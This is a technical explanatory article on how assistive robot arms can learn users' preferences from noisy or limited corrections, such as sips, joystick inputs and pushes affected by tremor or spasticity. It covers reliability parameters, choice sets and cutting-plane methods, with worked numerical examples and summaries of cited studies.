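| What happens | Change in features | Full rule | One-at-a-time rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| User lowers and levels the cup, wanting both | +0.4, −0.3 | +0.2, −0.15 | +0.2, 0 |
| User lowers the cup slightly and a spasm tips it | +0.1, +0.4 | +0.05, +0.2 | 0, +0.2 |
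| User lowers the cup with a tremor, over two time steps | +0.1, +0.3, then +0.1, −0.3 | +0.1, 0 | 0, 0 |

When the user wants both changes, the one-at-a-time rule ignores part of the push, and the user may have to push again. With the spasm, it learns only the unintended change. More surprisingly, the full rule handles the tremor perfectly, because the unwanted tilts cancel out and the wanted height changes add up. The one-at-a-time rule updates tilt at both steps and learns nothing about height.

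The robot could avoid the tremor problem by adding up the changes over the whole push before choosing a feature. In this example, the total would be 0.2 for closeness and zero for tilt, so the robot would correctly choose closeness. Adding up the changes would not help with a spasm that holds the cup at an angle.

Another person could push the arm on the user's behalf. Losey and O'Malley suggest that a therapist could adjust a rehabilitation robot in this way. *Therapist-Robot-Patient Physical Interaction is Worth a Thousand Words* (2026) tests a related arrangement, in which one person remotely guides another's arm through an exoskeleton. The people giving guidance felt more competent without a greater workload, but all participants were healthy, and the robot did not learn a preference from them. If a caregiver corrects an assistive arm, the robot learns what the caregiver thinks the user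 wants. Relying on a caregiver for corrections also takes away some of the user's independence, and people in the 2024 interviews wanted time without a caregiver.

### When the correction is a sip

A sip or a joystick movement can replace the push in Losey and colleagues' update. The designer treats the input as a push of fixed strength in the direction of the current control mode, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Users then don't need strength to correct the arm, and a weak user's soft sip counts as much as anyone else's.

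Control modes also prevent some unintended changes. In up/down mode, a sip lowers the cup without turning the wrist, so the slip in the original example can't happen. But if the user has lost track of the mode and the arm is in wrist mode, the sip changes only the tilt. Both rules then make the same wrong update to the objective, because there is no larger, deliberate change for the one-at-a-time rule to select.

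Even a perfectly executed sip can have several explanations. Lowering the cup brings it closer to the table, but may also take it further from the user's face or closer to a laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes keeping the robot's motion fixed and having the person move objects in a virtual copy of the room until that motion is acceptable. If moving the laptop away solves the problem, the laptop must have been the reason.

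They tested this with a cup beside a laptop, where only the laptop mattered. None of their models could distinguish the two objects when learning from corrections to the robot's motion, but one could when learning from changes to the scene. The researchers made all the changes themselves, so they have not shown that users would find this natural. Someone who can't push an arm might still be able to select and move a virtual laptop with a switch or their eyes, though each change would take time.

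A person using a sip-and-puff straw also loses the feedback that comes from touching the arm. In Losey and colleagues' system, the arm behaves like a spring centred on its planned path, so a person who is still holding it can feel whether the plan has changed. They kept this resistance when choosing how the robot replans, because without it people can't easily tell whether another correction is needed. For a sip-and-puff user, the robot would have to show the new path some other way, such as on a screen. Otherwise, the user may keep sipping after the robot has learned enough.

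## Setting how reliable the robot assumes the user to be

Losey and colleagues' update has no term for how reliable the user is, which amounts to setting the rationality coefficient β to 1 for everyone. Including β multiplies the learning rate:

θ_new = θ + αβ(Φ(ξ_intended) − Φ(ξ_planned))

In the earlier example, a push towards the table raised the weight on closeness by 0.2. With β at 5, the same push would raise it by 1, and with β at 0.2, by only 0.04. If β is too high, one slip can change the robot's behaviour drastically, and if it is too low, users have to repeat their corrections.

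### What one slip can do

In the earlier example of a user who wants the cup either low or high, a robot that assumes a β of 5 assigns a 99.3% probability to one preference after a single correction. If the user's true β is 1, 27% of their corrections point the wrong way, so the correction may well be a slip.

Later corrections can outweigh the slip. In this simple case, the direction with more corrections is always the more likely preference, whatever β the robot assumes, but β determines how large the majority must be before the robot is confident. The table shows what happens if the robot waits until it is 95% sure and then settles on that preference.

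| Assumed β | Majority needed | Average corrections the user gives | Chance of settling on the wrong preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 12% |
| 1 (correct) | 3 | 5.9 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12.9 | 0.2% |

Assuming a β of 0.5 almost eliminates mistakes, but the user has to give more than twice as many corrections as with the correct value. Experiments that give every learning method the same number of inputs can't show this extra work, which matters a great deal to someone who tires easily.

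### Fitting β to a known goal

Researchers often leave β at 1 or pick a value by rule of thumb. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek, Brown and Dragan estimate it from data instead. They tell a person what to aim for, record the person's feedback, and choose the β that makes it most probable. In the two-height example, that β is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right corrections to wrong ones. A user who gets 15 out of 20 right has an estimated β of 1.1.

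After 20 corrections, the true β could still plausibly be anywhere from just above 0 to about 2.4. If all 20 are right, the formula gives an infinite β, and the robot would treat the user's next slip as proof of what they want. A designer should cap β or have the robot average over plausible values. For example, a robot that considers 0.5 and 5 equally likely would be 81% sure after one correction, compared with 99.3% if it assumed 5.

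The person also has to understand and adopt the assigned goal. With an assistive arm, researchers could draw a line on the wall and ask the user to keep the cup below it. But a participant who finds the test confusing will look less reliable than they are, as probably happened in Nejati Javaremi and colleagues' calibration of a sip-and-puff straw. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that assigning goals may be difficult in some settings, and suggest that a robot could instead estimate β from feedback about an unknown goal by considering every goal the person might have.

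A known-goal test can also count the interface's errors as the user's. Suppose the user's true β is 1, but the straw reverses 10% of their corrections. The test would then give a β of 0.78. This predicts the right error rate when the better option is worth 1 more than the other, but when it is worth 5 more, the predicted rate is 2% and the actual rate is 11%, because the straw reverses 10% of corrections however large the difference in value is. It is better to measure the straw's errors separately, with an input distortion model, and fit β to the errors that remain.

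### Why it is safer to guess low

Ghosal and colleagues prove three propositions about what happens when the robot's β is wrong:

- If the user always makes the best choice, their true preference is among the best explanations of the feedback at any β. A robot that underestimates a reliable user may be hesitant, but the evidence doesn't mislead it.
- The higher the assumed β, the more confident the robot becomes, because it concentrates its belief on fewer possible preferences.
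- If the user makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true preference falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

If a slip lowers the user's reward by 1 unit, its probability under the user's true preference is at most 37% when the assumed reliability, β, is 1, and at most 0.7% when β is 5.

They also simulated people guiding an agent across a grid of coloured tiles. Each colour had its own reward, which the learning system had to infer from five pieces of feedback. These were demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or emergency stops, so the experiment did not test corrections directly. When people were very unreliable, the system behaved much better with a fitted β than with the default of 1, and about as well as with the true value. When people were more reliable than the default implied, using the default hardly worsened the system's behaviour but made its estimates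 of the rewards less accurate.

More recent simulations support underestimating the user's reliability when feedback is scarce. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generated demonstrations at four levels of reliability, from random to optimal, and had their system assume each level in turn. With few demonstrations, the system did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than they were. With more demonstrations, the best assumption was closer to the truth, but a slight underestimate was still safer than an overestimate.

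*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a theoretical paper, appears to conflict with this because it finds the Boltzmann-rational model robust to any error in β. The model is robust because a robot with unlimited data would know exactly how often the user makes each choice. If the user lowers the cup 73% of the time, a robot that assumes a β of 1 infers that a low cup is worth 1 more than a high one. A robot that assumes a β of 5 infers a difference of 0.2, but both robots carry the cup low. Overestimating β is dangerous mainly when data are scarce, as they normally are for a user who can give only a few corrections.

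### Seven people and a sliding dot

Ghosal and colleagues also tested their method on seven people aged 21 to 58 and reported no motor impairments among them. In sessions designed to last about 45 minutes, each person gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons in the coloured grid, covering five known goals. The researchers fitted β on four of the goals and tested the system on the fifth.

The demonstrations were deliberately difficult. Participants steered a dot with arrow keys at six steps per second, and if they did not press a key in time, the dot kept sliding in its last direction. An assistive arm causes a similar problem when it keeps moving while the user changes mode. Participants had no time limit for comparisons.

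Fitting β significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly anyway. The clearest improvement came when the system chose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). With only seven participants, the study provides little evidence about how much β varies between people, but it does show that the same person can be much less reliable with one kind of feedback than with another.

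In simulations, demonstrations taught the system more than comparisons when people were reliable but less when they were unreliable, even when β was the same for both types of feedback. This happens because a person giving a demonstration chooses among many options, some of which reveal very little about what they want.

Suppose a user can steer the cup along ten paths. One is worth 1 to someone who wants the cup low and −1 to someone who wants it high, a second has the opposite values, and the other eight are worth 0 to both. A user with a β of 5 picks one of the two informative paths 95% of the time, while a user with a β of 0.5 does so only 22% of the time. If the robot shows just the two informative paths and asks which is better, the less reliable user still picks the right one 73% of the time.

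A comparison between two paths is useful only if they differ in something that matters to the user. If the user cares about the cup's tilt and both paths have the same tilt, the user's choice is close to random. When the robot has many features to learn, it is more likely to ask about one the user doesn't care about, so a demonstration can be more useful than a comparison, even if the user is fairly unreliable.

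### Errors that do not average out

β describes how often a user makes mistakes, but it assumes that the mistakes have no consistent direction of their own. This is a reasonable description of tremor. It does not describe spasticity that always pulls a joystick the same way.

Suppose a user corrects the sideways position of the cup. Tremor scatters their corrections around the intended position with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and spasticity shifts every correction 2 cm to the left. Averaging reduces the typical error from tremor to 1 cm after 25 corrections and 0.5 cm after 100, but the average is still about 2 cm too far left. After 100 corrections, a robot that allows only for random error would calculate that its estimate is accurate to within about a centimetre, and would assign almost no probability to the position the user actually wants.

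The same problem arises when a user's input is weaker in one direction. For example, someone who wants the cup at medium height might puff ten times to move it up and sip ten times to move it down. If all the sips register but only four of the weaker puffs do, the robot receives ten corrections downward and four upward. With β set to 1 and only "low" and "high" to choose from, it assigns a 99.8% probability to the user wanting the cup low. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces this to 65%, but that only delays the mistake, because the probability is back at 99.8% after ten times as many corrections.

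Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, found something similar in language models trained on people's preferences between answers. They simulated annotators who, three times out of four, preferred an answer containing a reasoning error. The model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before training and about 1.7% of the time after it, whichever fixed β between 0.1 and 1 they used.

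Users can also be consistently wrong about what an input will do, for example when they think the arm is in up/down mode but it is in wrist mode. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that none of the standard models of human choice is robust to a wrong assumption about the effects of actions, but it doesn't show how large the resulting errors would be in practice. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or who paid attention only to the most intense moments, but it made no difference for people who were too optimistic about where their actions would lead.

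### Modelling the error itself

A robot that knows about a user's consistent error can learn more from some corrections than from others. Suppose spasticity pulls a user's joystick to the left, so that 95% of their corrections go left when they want the cup further left, but only 60% go right when they want it further right. If both wishes are equally likely beforehand, a correction to the left means a 70% chance that the user wants the cup further left. A correction to the right means a 92% chance that they want it further right, because the user rarely moves the joystick against the pull by accident.

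With a single β, the robot would treat both corrections as about 78% reliable. Giving a higher β to corrections from the user's "good" side would be worse, because the pull can produce those corrections by itself. Reliability has to depend on the direction the user wanted, and the robot infers that direction with Bayes' rule.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied this more generally by simulating people with several kinds of bias. When the system treated these people as merely unreliable, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial estimates. When it was given the kind of bias, it often did much better, even with the wrong value for the bias's strength. For an assistive arm, this suggests that it would be useful to know that a user pulls to the left, even without measuring exactly how far.

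Chan and colleagues' results look more pessimistic than those of Ghosal and colleagues, who found that the ordinary model with a fitted β could help with some biases. One likely reason is that Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, which made the system very confident in its mistakes. Fitting β limits the damage from a consistent error without correcting it, and in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a fitted β often still did much worse than a correct model of the bias.

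Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. In their driving simulation, a rational driver merged the same way whether they preferred a high or a low speed. A short-sighted driver merged normally if they preferred a low speed but started to overtake on the wrong side if they preferred a high one, which revealed the preference. The system could benefit from this only because it had an accurate model of the driver.

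People's errors also tend to persist over time, which the standard Boltzmann-rational model doesn't account for. If someone walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row, the standard model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) instead assume that a person chooses a whole way of behaving, with better ones exponentially more likely, and then sticks to it. Their model therefore predicts the longer route again.

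The researchers tested the new model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The standard model predicted players' actions no better than chance. Using less than three minutes of a player's recording, the new model did nearly as well as one trained on many other recordings. But the players' goal was known, and the researchers left learning unknown preferences to future work. They also warned that the model may fail for people whose actions are very far from optimal.

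The robot can distinguish a user's habits from their preferences only if it knows the goal. If a user always moves the cup left, they may like it there or their arm may pull that way, and more corrections of the same kind can't show which. Estimating β, the user's assumed reliability, at the same time as the preference could even make the problem worse, because a user who always errs in the same direction looks reliable.

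*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) uses known goals to repair people's corrections before the robot learns from them. People first complete calibration tasks for which the right corrections are known. A neural network learns how each person's corrections differ from the right ones, then adjusts the corrections they give on a new task. In an experiment with human participants, this improved the corrections by 63%. The published version, *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), notes that robots which learn by acting and receiving corrections can struggle when those corrections are poor. For assistive arms, the network would need calibration data from people with similar impairments, since it can't learn what spasms look like from people who don't have them.

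Horter and colleagues instead set β separately for each answer. A language model estimates how likely the answer is to reflect a known bias, and the system gives suspicious answers a lower β. This raised accuracy from 1.7% to 67.6%, but the improvement depended on how well the model recognised the bias. Performance rose by over 80 percentage points where the model was more than 85% accurate, and by at most one point where it was less than 55% accurate.

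An arm could similarly give less weight to sudden, forceful movements in the direction of a user's usual spasms. If it discounted them too heavily, the user could never teach it to move in that direction. Horter and colleagues raise a related concern about paternalism, because their system overrides what people said they preferred.

### One value per user or several

A single β also doesn't capture differences between interfaces and between times of day. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that models of human feedback should depend on the person and the situation, and should change over time with the person's energy and motivation. Their position paper includes no experiments, but a model that changes over time describes a person who tires during the day better than a fixed β does.

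A user's reliability also changes with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person can match the Boltzmann-rational model perfectly only if they can perfectly estimate the value of every option. A new user of a sip-and-puff straw doesn't yet know what each option will do, so a β estimated in their first week may be too low a month later.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses one β for demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections, and treats a correction as a choice between the robot's path and the corrected one. Research on language models has gone further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that even a separate β for each person stays the same across contexts, whereas newer models let it vary. In *Uncertainty Quantification for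 Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), reliability depends on the teacher's circumstances. A negative value in such a model could describe someone who usually picks the worse option, such as a user who has mixed up sipping and puffing.

More detailed models need more calibration. The table shows how much, assuming 20 corrections with a known goal for each value, 15 seconds per correction, and a user with two interfaces and six directions of movement.

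| Separate values for | Corrections | Time | What the robot can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user only | 20 | 5 minutes | Overall reliability |
| Each interface | 40 | 10 minutes | That the user is steadier with a joystick than a straw |
| Each interface and direction | 240 | 1 hour | That the user has a weak direction or a pull to one side |
| Each interface, direction and three times of day | 720 | 3 hours | That these errors change as the user tires |

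Few people with limited motor control could give 240 corrections in one session, and the effort would change their error rates. Even so, separate values for each direction are probably the most useful addition to a single β, because they can reveal consistent errors that more data would otherwise reinforce.

The robot can reduce the effort by starting its estimate for every direction at the user's overall error rate and changing it gradually. Suppose the user is wrong 25% of the time overall, but four of their first five upward corrections are wrong. If the robot gives the overall rate the same weight as ten corrections, it estimates an error rate of 43% for upward corrections, which is between the overall 25% and the 80% from those five corrections alone. As the user makes more upward corrections, the estimate depends more on them and less on the overall rate.

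A short test at the start of a session could show whether the user is having a bad day. Correcting the arm once in each of six directions while it holds an empty cup would take 90 seconds. If the user normally makes errors 10% of the time, three or more errors in six would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the robot would have good reason to lower β for that session. But with a lower β, the user must give more corrections to change what the robot has learned, on a day when they are least able to give them. The robot could instead obey that day's corrections without learning from them.

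## Learning when the interface cannot express what the user wants

Even a user who never makes a mistake may be unable to show the robot what they want. Suppose the best someone can do when steering an arm with a joystick is to spill three quarters of the coffee instead of all of it. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) shows that a standard learning system would infer that this person likes spilling coffee.

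### What the robot compares a motion with

The robot errs because it misjudges the choice set, which is the set of motions this user could have produced with this interface. The Boltzmann-rational model compares the user's motion with every motion in that set, and standard systems assume the set contains every motion the arm can make. Suppose the arm could spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee. A user who wants the cup upright values the share that stays in the cup, and a user who wants to spill it values the share that spills. The robot initially treats these two preferences as equally likely, sets β to 5, and observes the user spill 75%.

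| Motions the robot thinks the user could have made | Probability that the user wants the cup upright |
|---|---|
| All five | 8% |
| Spilling 75% or 100% (the truth) | 78% |
| Only the one the user made | 50% |

Repetition makes the overestimate more harmful. After three identical demonstrations, a robot that assumes all five motions are available gives "upright" a probability below 0.1%, while a robot with the correct set gives it 98%. Lowering β to treat the user as less reliable doesn't solve the problem, because the first robot favours "spill" at any β above zero.

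### Why it is safer to underestimate

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that overestimating what a user can do has a different worst case from underestimating it, assuming the user always makes the best choice available. If the robot overestimates the user, the set of motions it considers available to them may include one that serves their true preference better than the motion they chose. The robot then rules out the true preference and can become certain of a wrong one. If the robot underestimates the user, the chosen motion is still the best in the smaller set, so the true preference remains possible. At worst, the set contains only the chosen motion, which every preference explains equally well, and the robot learns nothing.

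Even when the robot learns nothing from a correction, it has wasted the effort of someone who tires easily. The guarantee also fails when users make mistakes. Suppose a user wants the cup upright and can choose between spilling 75, 85 or 100%, but spills 85% by mistake. If the robot considers all three options, with a β of 5, it still gives "upright" a probability of 54%. If it leaves out the 100% option, the probability falls to 38%, because the robot then compares the mistake only with the better option of spilling 75%.

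The robot can't simply wait for the user to reveal the whole set, since people who are trying to teach avoid their worst options. If a user can either tilt the mug or flip it over, and β is 5, each demonstration has at most a 0.67% chance of being a flip. The chance of seeing at least one flip in 50 demonstrations is therefore at most

1 − (1 − 0.0067)⁵⁰ = 29%

A short test would be quicker. The robot could ask the user to carry an empty cup as level as they can, which would roughly show the limits of their control.

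### Noisier, sparser and steadier alternatives

Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate a choice set from the user's own demonstrations. They assume that the user could also have made motions that are similar to these or simpler, and they create three kinds:

- Noisier motions bend the demonstrated path at random, as if the user had pressed the joystick slightly the wrong way.
- Sparser motions stay close to the demonstrated path but need less input. The algorithm minimises the squared distance from the path plus a penalty on the total input.
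- Steadier motions also stay close to the path, but the penalty is on changes in the input, so the user would hold the joystick nearly still.

A user who keeps adjusting the robot's wrist to save some of the coffee will spill less than most alternative motions would. The robot can therefore infer that the user was trying to keep the cup upright and plan a better motion than any the user demonstrated.

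This reasoning suits a user who has difficulty with the number of inputs a task requires, but it suits a user with a tremor less well. A steadier input may be better but impossible for that user, so it doesn't belong in the choice set. If the robot included it, it would treat the shaking as something the user chose over a smooth motion. If the robot has information about the tremor, it should leave out the steadier alternatives or remove the tremor from the input before generating alternatives.

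In simulations, robots became too confident when they overestimated the user and stayed too cautious when they underestimated the user. One simulated user had to guide three cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time, much as a sip-and-puff user controls one movement of the arm at a time.

Jonnavittula and Losey then recruited ten Virginia Tech students, with an average age of 22, and reported no motor impairments among them. Each student used a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-joint Franka arm and gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. The researchers made every task impossible or very difficult to demonstrate properly:

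| Task | Built-in handicap |
|---|---|
| Drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle | The arm had to rotate around the obstacle, but the joystick controlled only the hand's position |
| Stack a marker precisely | The researchers added random noise to the arm's motion |
| Carry coffee upright | Moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup |

The robot estimated the students' objective more accurately with the generated alternatives than when it assumed they could demonstrate anything. It also did better than with noisy alternatives alone, and the students rated it significantly higher.

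These handicaps imitate a restrictive interface reasonably well, but not an impaired body. They were the same for every student and stayed constant during the session, whereas spasms and fatigue vary from person to person and change within a session. The method also has settings that need tuning and may depend on the task, and a user with limited motor control would have to supply the demonstrations to tune them.

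### The choice set of a single breath

Jonnavittula and Losey studied whole demonstrations, but the choice set matters just as much for a correction. In the earlier cup example, the arm is holding the cup too high and slightly tipped. The arm is in up/down mode, and the user lowers the cup with one sip. The robot starts with even odds that the user minds the tilt.

Suppose lowering the cup is worth 1 to the user, levelling it is worth 1 if they mind the tilt and 0 if they don't, and β is 1. If the robot assumes that the user could just as easily have levelled the cup, or done both or neither, the sip reduces the probability that they mind the tilt from 50% to 35%. Two more such sips later reduce it to 13%. The robot becomes more confident that the user doesn't mind the tilt, even though the control mode gave them no way to level the cup.

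If the choice set contains only what a breath can do in up/down mode, the sip gives no evidence about the tilt, and the probability stays at 50%. This slightly underestimates the user's options, because the user could have switched to wrist mode. A more accurate set includes levelling but subtracts a penalty for the effort of the mode switches. If that penalty is 3 on the same scale, one sip reduces the probability only to 48%.

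A correction is also evidence against the motion it replaced. *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, by Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons, uses the corrected motion as an example to follow and the motion it replaced as an example to avoid. This improved the robot's performance significantly more than learning from the corrected motion alone. The eight participants, aged 18 to 35 with no reported motor impairments, corrected the arm by hand, so they could express far more than a sip-and-puff user can.

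### Learning from the direction alone

Another way to avoid overestimating users is to infer less from each correction. With Losey and colleagues' update, a bigger push changes the weights more. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) uses only the direction. The robot then infers from "lower" only that some lower path would be better, not how much lower. This suits a straw, which registers direction much better than amount.

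The method requires each correction to point less than 90 degrees away from the direction that would improve the motion fastest. Half of all possible inputs meet this condition. When the size of a correction also matters, the condition is stricter, because near the desired motion a push in the right direction can go too far and make the motion worse.

Control modes can still block a correction. If the cup's height is the only problem and the arm is in wrist mode, no input brings the cup closer to the right height until the user switches modes.

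Each correction tells the robot which side of a boundary the true objective weights θ lie on:

h · θ + b < 0

The robot calculates h and b from the correction and its planned motion. The boundary, called a cutting plane, always passes through the robot's current estimate of θ. The robot discards everything on the wrong side, moves its estimate to the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region, and plans again. With this choice of centre and r weights to learn, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining region. Ten corrections leave at most 0.1% of the original region with two weights, but up to 11% with five and 35% with ten. The user may therefore need more breaths to correct the robot for each feature the designer adds.

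Jin and colleagues tested the method on 17 volunteers from Purdue's engineering college, aged 20 to 37, and reported no motor impairments among them. The volunteers used a keyboard to teach a simulated arm to reach a target past an obstacle and a simulated drone to fly through a gate. Jin and colleagues compared the method with an update like that of Losey and colleagues, in which the length of each key press set the size of the correction.

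| Measure | Arm, direction only | Arm, with size | Drone, direction only | Drone, with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 98% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 | 3.3 | 12.2 |

Needing a third as many corrections would greatly help someone who tires easily. However, a round counted as successful once the robot reached its target safely, which many different weights would achieve, so learning exactly how high someone likes their cup could take more corrections. Participants could also press several keys at once, which a straw doesn't allow.

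### What one wrong direction does

A cutting plane removes possibilities permanently, so one misread correction can rule out what the user wants. Suppose the only unknown is the cup's height, which can be anywhere from 0 to 40 cm above the table. The user wants 12 cm, and the robot starts at 20 cm. The user sips to lower the cup, but the straw registers a puff. The robot discards every height below 20 cm and moves to 30 cm. Four correct sips then bring the cup to 25, 22.5, 21.3 and 20.6 cm, but no number of further sips will bring it below 20 cm.

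Early mistakes do the most damage because the robot is still discarding large regions. In this example, a wrong first correction can leave the cup up to 20 cm from where the user wants it, compared with at most 1.25 cm for a wrong fifth correction. New users are therefore likely to make their most harmful mistakes while still learning to use the straw. If the straw reverses one correction in ten, the chance that the first ten are all right is 35%.

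Jin and colleagues allow for noise by averaging several corrections before each cut. With three equally strong corrections per cut, the majority points the wrong way only 2.8% of the time, and the chance of ten correct cuts rises to 75%, but the user has to give 30 corrections instead of ten. Averaging can't remove a consistent pull to one side. It also won't help if the user accepts two different motions, such as passing the cup to the left or right of a jug, and switches between them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail in such cases.

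A more recent method replaces the strict cut with a vote. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask people to choose between two motions at a time and collect the answers in batches. They prove that under strict cutting, a single false answer permanently removes the true objective. Their system therefore keeps every objective that agrees with enough of the batch. If it allows for two false answers in ten, it keeps any objective that matches at least eight.

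The same idea could work for directional corrections. Suppose the arm tries the cup at 10, 20 and 30 cm, and the user wants it at 12 cm. The user puffs to raise it at 10 and sips to lower it at 20 and 30, but the straw records the sip at 20 as a puff. Strict cutting then leaves only heights from 20 to 30 cm, which excludes the right one. Keeping every height that agrees with at least two of the three corrections leaves 10 to 40 cm. That range includes the right height, but the robot has learned only that the cup shouldn't go below 10 cm.

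In a simulated walking task with 30% false answers, Xie and colleagues' method achieved 88% of the score of a system that knew the true objective, compared with 59% for an established method. The test used simulated users instead of people. These users gave the same share of false answers in every batch, and the researchers set the method's tolerance for false answers to match that share.

A straw's errors would be less evenly spread. If it reverses 10% of answers at random, about 7% of ten-answer batches will contain three or more errors. If the robot allows for two errors per batch, the chance that at least one of ten batches exceeds that limit is about 52%. Allowing for three lowers the chance to 12%, but the robot then discards less after each batch, so the user has to answer more questions.

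### Giving one input a richer meaning

Cautious inference leaves the interface as it is, but designers can also make the interface more expressive by changing what an input does. For example, one sip could lower the cup and level it at the same time.

Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021), in *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations*, developed such a method for industrial tasks such as sanding and cleaning aircraft surfaces. In corrective shared autonomy, the robot carries out a task by itself and adds the user's corrections to its planned motion:

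robot's state = planned state + f(user's input)

The function f determines which variables an input changes and by how much. Hagenow and colleagues derive it from expert demonstrations, assuming that users will want to correct the robot in the same ways that experts' motions differ. They align the recordings in time and apply principal component analysis, which finds the combination of variables that differs most between demonstrations. If experts sand hard patches with more force, a faster tool and slower travel, a single control can change all three. A separate override allows corrections larger than any difference between the experts.

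Suppose three people carried the coffee cup to the table, and halfway there they held it at heights of 35, 25 and 15 cm with tilts of 15, 10 and 5 degrees. Their movements differ mainly in height and tilt, which change together, so one sip could lower the cup by 10 cm and reduce its tilt by 5 degrees. A sip-and-puff user would no longer need to change mode to adjust both.

The robot now has a much clearer choice set, since the user can only move the cup one way or the other along this combination. But it can't tell whether the user sipped to correct the height or the tilt. Losey and colleagues' full update would change both weights, so a user who cared only about height would cause unintended learning every time. If the three people had all held the cup perfectly level, tilt would not have varied, and the single control could not correct it. The demonstrations should therefore come from people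 with different preferences, not only from experts who carry a cup the same way.

Hagenow and colleagues note that the best combination can change during a task. They suggest changing it slowly or displaying what the control currently does. Otherwise, the user faces the same difficulty as with control modes.

A neural network can learn a more flexible mapping. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) introduced learned latent actions, in which a network combines the user's input with the robot's current situation to produce a movement of the whole arm. Pushing a joystick forward might move the hand towards a nearby cup and turn the wrist to grasp it. In *Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), each training example consists of the robot's current state, the state the user wants next, and the input that should take it from the first to the second. Designers can generate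 these inputs with a fixed rule, or show people two positions of the arm and ask which input they would use to move between them.

### Measuring when the mapping is unsure

Learned mappings can be wrong about a new user without indicating any uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues train the network to predict a range for each joint's speed as well as a single best guess. They then use adaptive conformal prediction to adjust the ranges to the individual user, so that 90% of the user's intended movements fall inside them. The system widens later ranges when one misses the intended movement and gradually narrows them when one contains it. A wide range signals that the robot should stop or ask the user.

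One test used a Jaco arm and 14 demonstrations of grasping a cup, half by the handle and half by the lip. For a new set of grasps by the lip, the unadjusted ranges contained the intended movement 53% of the time, and the adjusted ranges contained it 93% of the time. The arm's uncertainty was highest at the start and just before the grasp, where the demonstrators had differed.

In another test, three people with technical backgrounds but no experience with this kind of steering watched the arm move and chose the joystick inputs they would have used. The unadjusted ranges contained the right movement less than 10% of the time. Adjusting them raised this figure closer to 90%, though it stayed below that. Zhao and colleagues reported no impairments among the three participants. In the cup test, one of the researchers supplied the new grasps.

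The guarantee applies only in the long run. With Zhao and colleagues' settings, the share of misses after T inputs is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the 10% target. One of their test movements had 35 steps, too few for the guarantee to rule out any miss rate. Guaranteeing a rate within five percentage points of the target would take 3,620 inputs, and after each one the system would have to find out which movement the user had intended. In practice, the ranges adapted much faster, but the guarantee doesn't help someone who can give only a few labelled inputs.

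### A correction to the mapping or to the goal?

A learned mapping makes corrections harder to interpret. Suppose a user pushes the joystick forward, the arm reaches for the cup's handle, and the user then pushes left. They may prefer to hold the cup by the lip, or they may have expected "forward" to move the hand straight ahead. The robot should update θ in the first case and the mapping in the second.

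If the robot is learning both at once, more data may not help. Suppose it doesn't know whether the user thinks a puff raises or lowers the cup, or whether they want it high or low, and all four combinations are equally likely. The user gives the input that they believe will produce the right movement 90% of the time. After one puff, the probabilities are:

| The user thinks a puff | Wants the cup high | Wants the cup low |
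|---|---|---|
| Raises the cup | 45% | 5% |
| Lowers the cup | 5% | 45% |

After ten puffs, the robot is almost sure that the user either wants the cup high and thinks a puff raises it, or wants it low and thinks a puff lowers it. It can't distinguish between these, so the probability that the user wants the cup high is still 50%. Under this model, the robot can't become more certain of what the user wants than of what the user thinks a puff does. If it starts out 95% sure that the user thinks a puff raises the cup, repeated puffs can make it at most 95% sure that they want it high.

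Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect uncertainty but can't distinguish varied preferences from imprecise control. The mapping may also reflect the preferences of the people who trained it. If most of them took cups by the handle, "forward" will tend to mean "towards the handle", and a user who prefers the lip will seem to be steering badly.

The robot needs evidence about the mapping that doesn't depend on the user's preference. One way to get it is to show the user a movement and ask which input they would use to produce it, since they can answer whether or not they like the movement. A separate signal of success also helps, as in Chen and colleagues' gaze system, where users pressed a button to report whether the arm had done what they wanted.

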